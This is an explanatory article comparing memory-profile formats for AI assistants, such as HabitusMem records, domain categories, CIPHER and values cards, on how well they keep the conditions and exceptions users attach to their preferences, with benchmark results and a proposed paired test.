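The researchers could trace about 84% of the entries directly to something the user had said. Some of the other 16%, or roughly 330 entries, may still be reasonable inferences. About 52% of all entries contained what the researchers classified as psychological insights, such as personality traits and motivations, which are easy to overgeneralize from a single remark. The users were volunteers, and the entries came from the older list, so the figures may not apply to the new summaries.

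The 84% is also weak evidence that profiles keep the conditions users attach to their preferences. "Likes short answers" would count as grounded because it can be traced to Ruth's message, even though half of her sentence is missing. To measure that loss, auditors would have to start from the conversations, mark every preference stated with a condition or exception, and count how many profile entries keep that qualification.

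## Experiments with profile formats that keep exceptions

Researchers have tested several profile formats that record where a preference applies. The table shows how Ruth's three remarks might look in some of these formats, next to the flat list from her original profile.

| Format | Entries for Ruth | Words | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | Likes short answers; is vegetarian | 5 | Debugging, spiders, and whose diet it was |
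| Plain sentences | Likes short answers, except when debugging code, when she wants every step. Never show pictures of spiders. | 17 | Nothing lasting |
| Groups by domain | Employment: Likes short answers, except when debugging code, when she wants every step. Personal: Never show pictures of spiders. | 19 | Nothing lasting |
| Preferences linked to contexts | Short answers (linked to a question about trains); every step explained (linked to a crash report) | 5, plus the contexts | Spiders |
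| Values card | Understanding the fault: follow each step until I can see why the code fails | 14 | Short answers, spiders |
| Rules with quotations | Likes short answers, except when debugging code ("I like short answers, except when I'm debugging code. Then take me through every step."). Never show pictures of spiders ("never show me pictures of spiders"). | 33 | Nothing lasting |

The plain sentences are only 12 words longer than the flat list, and they correctly omit the pizza. So a profile can record Ruth's wishes correctly without special fields or the two-row preference table of a CP-net. Experiments have to show whether a more elaborate format makes the summarizer less likely to drop a condition, or the reader model more likely to follow it.

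### Belief records written for each request

HabitusMem has the most detailed format, with its fields for claim, evidence, scope and status. Ruth's remarks would fill four records, if the evidence field numbers only her own messages:

| Claim | Evidence | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers short answers | Message 2 | Except when debugging code | Active |
| Wants every step explained | Message 2 | When debugging code | Active |
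| Ordered a vegetarian pizza | Message 3 | Friday's guests only | Active |
| Never wants pictures of spiders | Message 4 | Always | Active |

In the one-line format that Lu and colleagues use, which repeats the field names, these records take 51 words, three times as many as the plain sentences. But the reader model wouldn't receive all four records. The summarizer keeps no profile between requests. For each new request, it rereads the raw conversations and writes only the records that matter for that request. When Ruth asks about trains, it could pass on only "prefers short answers" without doing any harm.

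Lu and colleagues justify this with an argument about limited space. Suppose a user has two unrelated yes-or-no preferences, each equally likely to go either way, and the profile has room for one yes or no. Without access to the next request, the summarizer can do no better than record one of the preferences. The reader model then always gets that preference right and gets the other right half the time, for an average error rate of 25%. A summarizer given the request first can record the preference it involves, which lowers the error rate to zero. With a fixed amount of space, access to the request can never make the best possible profile worse, although a real summarizer may fail to benefit from it.

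The summarizer is Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model. Lu and colleagues first trained it on 1,598 sets of records that a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote from the histories of 799 simulated users. They then trained it on 18,529 examples, each with a request and a set of records that began with the preference the request depended on. In the last stage, they mixed these examples with three further tasks: updating records after new messages, selecting records for a question, and selecting the exact details needed for a purchase.

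In those 18,529 examples, every record at the top has the scope "always". The researchers generated these records from the benchmark's annotations using three templates, for active, updated and withdrawn preferences, and none of the templates allows a narrower scope. If the summarizer learned to write "when debugging code", it must have learned this from records that models wrote. Lu and colleagues checked the format of those records but not their content.

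### Results against summaries and full histories

Lu and colleagues tested HabitusMem with two large reader models. PersonaMem-v2 has 5,000 multiple-choice questions about simulated users whose preferences may change or who may ask the assistant to forget something. In VitaBench 2.0, the reader model uses tools to carry out 771 tasks, such as ordering food or booking travel, and tries each one four times. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly and the share of tasks completed in all four attempts:

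| Memory | Questions, Qwen3.5-397B | Questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Tasks, Qwen3.5-397B | Tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 26.6% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Mem0 | 47.0% | 41.2% | 6.4% | 4.8% |
| Rewritten summary | 48.4% | 43.8% | 7.0% | 8.7% |
| HabitusMem | 53.7% | 48.4% | 13.1% | 12.8% |
| Full history | 56.9% | 52.7% | 13.0% | 11.0% |

HabitusMem beat Mem0 and the rewritten summary on both benchmarks. On the questions, it had an advantage over the competing systems because it was trained on other users from PersonaMem-v2. Its lead on VitaBench is more convincing because it had no training on that benchmark, but the summary did slightly better there on a more lenient measure, the share of tasks completed at least once. Lu and colleagues suggest that the reader model has to infer the user's choice from a summary again at each attempt, while a record that states the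 choice makes the result more consistent.

The full history scored higher than HabitusMem on the questions overall and in eight of the nine task types. In the ninth, general knowledge, HabitusMem was ahead with both reader models. On those questions, the full history lowered Qwen's accuracy from 64% with no memory to 52%, perhaps by distracting it, but raised DeepSeek's from 37% to 53%. On the tool-use tasks, HabitusMem beat the full history with Qwen by only one task out of 771. When the reader models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list, HabitusMem scored higher than the full history with both, by 33 points to 23 for Qwen and 38 to 30 for DeepSeek. The options in a multiple-choice question may help a model identify which part of a long history to use.

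On PersonaMem-v2, the summarizer reads only the first 32,000 characters of the log, typically about 7,100 tokens out of about 31,900. If Ruth had mentioned spiders late in such a history, no format could have kept the wish. A version that reserved most of the space for recent messages was about three points less accurate with Qwen, so the preferences that matter in this benchmark may tend to come early, which would be a poor assumption for a real user.

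The approach also moves work from the reader model to the summarizer. The reader model receives about 515 tokens instead of the full history, which is 62 times longer, but the summarizer must run again for each new request. Processing 5,000 requests took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or around 17 seconds each. That might be too slow for simple requests, such as Ruth asking for a train time.

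### How much the fields add

To isolate the effect of the format, Lu and colleagues trained another summarizer on the same examples with the evidence, scope and status fields removed, so it wrote plain bullet points. They also tested HabitusMem without the request, and an untrained Qwen3.5-9B with and without the request.

| Summarizer | Questions, Qwen3.5-397B | Questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Tasks, Qwen3.5-397B | Tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
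|---|---|---|---|---|
| HabitusMem | 53.7% | 48.4% | 13.1% | 12.8% |
| Same training, plain text | 52.4% | 46.5% | 17.3% | 13.6% |
| HabitusMem without the request | 40.0% | 33.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Untrained, with the request | 39.3% | 34.5% | 16.2% | 8.7% |
| Untrained, without the request | 38.3% | 32.9% | 8.4% | 8.4% |

The fields raised accuracy on the questions by only 1.3 and 1.9 percentage points, while removing the request lowered it by about 14. Replacing the request with an irrelevant one for a book on European history lowered accuracy by about the same amount, so the summarizer was using the request's content. But it needed training to do this, since giving the request to the untrained model barely improved its accuracy.

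Both reader models completed more tasks in all four attempts with plain text than with HabitusMem. The difference with DeepSeek wasn't statistically significant, and HabitusMem had a slightly higher average reward. Results on this benchmark also vary between runs. DeepSeek completed 12.8% of the tasks in all four attempts with HabitusMem in this comparison, but 15.1% elsewhere in the paper with what appears to be the same summarizer. That difference is larger than the one between the two formats.

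These results don't show that scope is unimportant, because the comparison removed all three fields together and a plain bullet point can still include "except when debugging". Most of the questions probably don't depend on a condition, so the average could hide a larger benefit on those that do. The results are, however, evidence against using HabitusMem's record format for a standing profile. When the records were written without the request, Qwen was less accurate than with no memory (40.0% against 44.6%), although Lu and colleagues didn't design the system to work that way.

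### Direct probes of scope

An appendix to the paper comes closer to measuring what happens to a condition when a history is summarized. Lu and colleagues wrote short histories on ten topics in which a user states a preference, either unconditionally or only for occasions with a partner. Each history is followed by a multiple-choice question about what to recommend to the user and partner, or to the user alone. The summarizer receives the history and the question, while the reader model receives only the summarizer's records and the question.

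| Preference | Question | HabitusMem, Qwen | HabitusMem, DeepSeek | Plain text, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always applies | With partner | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Always applies | Alone | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Only with partner | With partner | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Only with partner | Alone | 10/10 | 2/10 | 7/10 |

All the errors are in the last row, the only one that requires the reader model to refrain from applying a preference. The HabitusMem summarizer recorded the condition in all ten cases, so DeepSeek's eight failures are errors in reading the profile. A profile could likewise record Ruth's exception perfectly and still work with only some reader models.

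The fields may have helped Qwen, which got three more answers right with them than with plain text. But the two formats gave different results on just three topics, and if they were equally good, all three would favor the same format one time in four. The researchers didn't try the plain-text summarizer with DeepSeek, where there was more room for a difference.

Withdrawn preferences were even harder for the models to handle. HabitusMem marked all of them as retracted, but Qwen followed the retraction in one case out of ten and DeepSeek in two out of ten.

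Another set of probes resembles Ruth's pizza order. In one, a user buys jasmine tea as a birthday gift for a sister, then asks for a suggestion for themselves. Both summarizers recorded in all ten cases that the item was a gift. The reader models almost always recommended it anyway. The answer key counts this as wrong, but the recommendation was reasonable because each user had earlier expressed a personal interest in the item, as in "I've really gotten into jasmine tea lately". These probes show that a summarizer can record who a purchase was for, at least when the history is only a few messages long.

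### Grouping memories by domain

Sorting a profile under headings takes much less computation than writing new records for every request. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, had a language model sort each user's memories into eleven categories, such as health, employment and finance, without changing their wording. A second version let the model add up to two categories of its own, and a third divided each category into subcategories.

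They tested seven models on PersistBench, a benchmark that pairs stored memories with requests. In 200 pairs, the memories come from a part of the user's life that has nothing to do with the request. Another model scores three replies to each request from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more for any of them counts as leakage. A further 100 pairs test whether the model uses a memory that would help. The table gives average failure rates over the seven models:

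| Memory and instructions | Leakage | Failure to use a helpful memory |
|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 56.2% | 23.3% |
| Eleven fixed categories | 50.5% | 24.4% |
| Categories the model can add to | 47.4% | 20.7% |
| Flat list, told to ignore memories unless clearly needed | 28.1% | 31.6% |
| Added categories with the same instruction | 25.4% | 30.7% |
| Strict retrieval by similarity | 24.4% | 71.3% |

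In one example, a marketing strategist at a shipping company asks for a plan to launch a fast delivery service. The stored memories include the death of the user's sister in a collision with a truck. Given the flat list, GPT-OSS-120B added a safety section to the business plan and called it "especially resonant given your personal connection to road safety". With the memories under headings, it wrote a plan that did not refer to the sister's death.

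Flexible categories reduced leakage by 8.8 percentage points without making the models less likely to use helpful memories. Subcategories reduced it by only 4.2 points. The instruction to ignore memories unless they were clearly needed reduced leakage much more, as an instruction about appropriateness did in *BenchPreS*, but here it made the models miss more helpful memories. Strict retrieval removed leakage largely by removing the memories, including most of the useful ones. Adding flexible categories to the restrictive instruction gave slightly better results on both measures than the instruction alone, but the one-point difference in the use of helpful memories could be due to chance.

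A heading roughly limits where a memory applies, and it helps most when both the memory and the request clearly belong to one category. Ruth's preference about length doesn't clearly belong to any one category. Under "employment", it might not affect an answer about trains, and under "personal", it would join the least specific group, where the models placed most memories. A wrong heading can also make things worse. In one case, the sorting model put a friend's stroke under the user's own health. In another, the user asked how a church committee should treat a single mother who depended on its support fund, and GLM-4.7 applied the user's views on evicting tenants, which were under "finance".

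The method puts memories under headings without changing their wording, so it can't restore a lost condition or correct a false entry such as "Is vegetarian."

### Learning a preference for each context

Instead of describing a situation in words, a system can store the situation itself and look for similar ones later. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, use this approach for writing assistants. They call the general framework PRELUDE and their method CIPHER. It learns from the changes a user makes to the assistant's drafts:

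1. The system converts the new document into an embedding and finds the most similar documents it has handled before, either one or five.
2. It retrieves the preference it inferred for each of them. If there are five, a language model combines them into one short phrase.
3. The assistant writes a draft that follows this preference, and the user edits it.
4. If the edits are substantial, a language model infers a preference that would explain them. Otherwise the system keeps the preference it used. In both cases it stores the preference with the embedding of the document.

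To test CIPHER, Gao and colleagues had GPT-4 play a user whose preferences depended on the kind of document. This user wanted bullet points for Wikipedia articles, playful storytelling for news and a question-and-answer format for film reviews. The assistant didn't know which kind of document it had received. Over 200 rounds, the researchers added up the number of tokens the user had to insert, delete or replace:

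| What the assistant learned | Edits to summaries | Edits to emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference from the first five rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One preference, updated every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER, combining five preferences | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The true preference, supplied each time | 6,573 | 1,851 |

This is a rare direct measurement of the harm a flat rule can do. For summaries, the user had to edit at least 20% more when the assistant applied a single preference to all documents than when it had learned nothing, because that preference pushed it toward a style that was wrong for most of the documents. For emails, a single preference helped a little, perhaps because the preferences overlapped more. CIPHER did better on both tasks, achieving about 37% of the possible reduction in editing for summaries and 72% for emails.

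CIPHER still confused contexts. Gao and colleagues checked whether each learned preference was closer to the true one than to the preferences for other kinds of document. For summaries, it was in 48% of rounds, compared with 20% for guessing. In one published example, the simulated user wanted abstracts of research papers summarized in the style of a tweet with emojis, but CIPHER learned "whimsical bullet-point summaries with emojis". The bullet points probably came from the user's preference for Wikipedia articles.

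CIPHER's prompts also favor common preferences over unusual ones. When the language model infers a preference from an edit, the prompt asks for a generic one and tells the model to "only recommend those preferences that are widely used". When the model combines five preferences, it must name the most represented ones. If four of the five documents nearest to Ruth's crash report were questions about trains, the combined preference would be "short answers". Retrieving only one preference avoids this, but combining five led to slightly less editing in these tests because the preferences were few and came up equally often.

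Because CIPHER learns from edits, it would never record the spiders unless the assistant had already put one in a draft. Ruth's pizza order wouldn't lead to a false entry either, because she didn't edit anything.

Gao and colleagues consider it an advantage that users can view and change what the system has learned. But CIPHER stores the context only as an embedding, so Ruth could read "every step explained" in her profile without being able to see when the system would apply it, which is what she would most need to check.

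The evidence from people is limited. Three people edited 20 summaries according to preferences the researchers had assigned. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preference. Nobody has shown in this setup that the method can learn a real person's own conditional preferences.

### Values cards

A profile can also record what a person is trying to achieve in a situation. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes "values cards" for this. It defines a value as the things a person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice, provided that these matter to the person in themselves and not just as a means to something else. For someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a friend, looking for one that allows an intimate conversation reflects a value, while looking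 for one that is open does not.

Each card has a title, a one-sentence summary and a list of what the person attends to. The cards come from a chat in which GPT-4 asks about the person's choices, times when they acted on the value, or someone they admire. The questions make general statements more specific. For example, "honesty" might become a concern with the limits of one's evidence or a habit of noticing how others could misunderstand one's words.

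The situation is recorded in the "moral graph" rather than on the card. Each arrow in this network connects two cards and names a context, such as "when advising someone in distress". The arrow means that participants consider the second value wiser than the first in that context. To collect these judgments, GPT-4 writes a story about someone who moves from one value to the other, and participants decide whether that person became wiser. An arrow enters the graph if a majority agrees.

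Ruth's preference would need two cards, perhaps "getting to the point" and "understanding the fault", and an arrow from the first to the second with the context "when debugging". In other contexts the arrow might point the other way. But her wish for short answers may be only a convenience, and her wish about spiders isn't a value, so under the definition neither would get a card. The graph also combines many people's judgments to guide one model for everyone. To turn it into a personal profile, a developer would have to keep only the arrows Ruth agreed with.

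Klingefjord and colleagues tested the process with 500 Americans and three divisive requests, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Each participant chose one request, and also saw cards that others had written for that request and for the other two. Participants selected the cards they thought would be wise to apply, choosing 38.2% of those written for their own request and 38.3% of those written for the others. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as evidence that the values generalize to new situations, as they wanted. But it also suggests that a card's text contains little information about where the value applies, which is less encouraging for keeping exceptions. A developer who stored the cards without the arrows would lose the conditions.

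### Quotations and confirmation

A simpler option is to keep the user's own words beside each rule. Even the flawed entry "is vegetarian" would do less damage if the profile added, "Order a vegetarian pizza for tonight, my guests don't eat meat." Ruth or a careful reader model could then see that the entry doesn't follow from the quote. HabitusMem's evidence field usually gives only a message number, such as "message 3". Someone with access to the log can look up the message, but the reader model can't, so it has no way to find out about the guests.

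The quotation shouldn't replace the rule, because in Feng, Ma and Chersoni's experiment a plain statement often worked where the user's own words hadn't. The summarizer also has to choose a quotation that includes the exception. "I like short answers" quotes Ruth exactly but omits hers. A developer could require the summarizer to quote the whole sentence and the one after it, since Ruth explained what she wanted for debugging in a second sentence. When a system infers preferences from behavior, as CIPHER does, there is no sentence to quote, though an edited draft could serve as the evidence.

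Quotations reveal errors only if someone checks them. The assistant could instead ask the user to confirm a rule before storing it. In the study by Klingefjord and colleagues, participants edited their card until they were satisfied with it, and 89.1% felt well represented by the process. This suggests that people can review a written account of what they care about. The study had no group that skipped this step, so it doesn't show how much the review improved the cards. The whole process, including the judgments about other people's values, took a typical participant 15 minutes. That would be far too long for confirming a preference about train times.

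A single question would often be enough if it covers the limits of the rule. If the assistant asks, "Do you like short answers?", Ruth will say yes and confirm a wrong rule. Asking "Should I keep answers short for everything?" gives her a reason to mention debugging. The assistant could also show the quotation to remind her of what she said.

Asking about every entry would be tiresome, so the assistant should ask only when the chance that an entry is wrong, multiplied by the total harm the error would cause, exceeds the annoyance of the question. Suppose a question causes Ruth 1 unit of annoyance and a reply of the wrong length causes her 2 units of harm. For a single reply, the assistant should ask only if the entry is more than 50% likely to be wrong. If the entry will affect 20 debugging requests, the possible harm is 40, and any chance of error above 2.5% justifies asking. For a meal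 that makes her nephew ill, with its invented harm of 1,000, the threshold falls to one in a thousand. When a condition is rare but has serious consequences, confirmation seems a better safeguard than any of the formats, because it doesn't depend on the summarizer identifying what matters.

### A paired test

None of these experiments compares the formats with one another on conditions that real users have stated. A suitable test would put the same request to the reader model inside and outside the condition, as Lu and colleagues did in their scope probes. Ruth might write, "Why does it keep stopping?" In one version, her previous message is about a train, and in the other, it is about her program. The test also needs a second history, in which she never mentions debugging:

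| What Ruth said earlier | "It" is her train | "It" is her program |
|---|---|---|
| "I like short answers." | Short | Short |
| "I like short answers, except when I'm debugging code. Then take me through every step." | Short | Every step |

The first row is necessary because many models explain programming errors at length anyway. Without it, a model that ignored the profile could appear to follow her exception. The request shouldn't contain the word "debugging", or the reader model could succeed by matching words.

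Researchers should count the second row as correct only if both replies are correct. The flat rule "likes short answers" then scores 50% on individual replies but 0% on pairs, no matter how rarely Ruth debugs anything. *PairPref* also scores pairs, but it uses exceptions the user never stated.

To tell writing errors from reading errors, researchers could run each pair with four kinds of text in the prompt: nothing about Ruth, the full transcript, the summarizer's profile, and a profile that includes the condition and was written and checked by a person. If the reader model fails with the checked profile, it has made a reading error. If it succeeds with the checked profile but fails with the summarizer's, the summarizer has either dropped the condition or worded it badly, and reading its profile will show which. Comparing results from the summarizer's profile with those from the full transcript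 shows whether summarizing helped or hurt overall.

For a fair comparison, every format should have the same number of tokens, since belief records would otherwise have three times as much space as plain sentences. Researchers should also report separately on profiles written before the request was known, because HabitusMem's results depend heavily on seeing the request first. Ten topics are too few. If one format succeeded where the other failed on 20% of pairs, and the reverse happened on 5%, a study would need about 85 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

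Probes for one-off remarks should keep the request the same and vary the reason for the pizza order. A month after the order, Ruth asks the assistant to choose her dinner. Steak is a reasonable suggestion if she ordered for her guests, but a mistake if she doesn't eat meat herself. This assumes that she has said nothing else on the subject, unlike the users in the jasmine tea probes.
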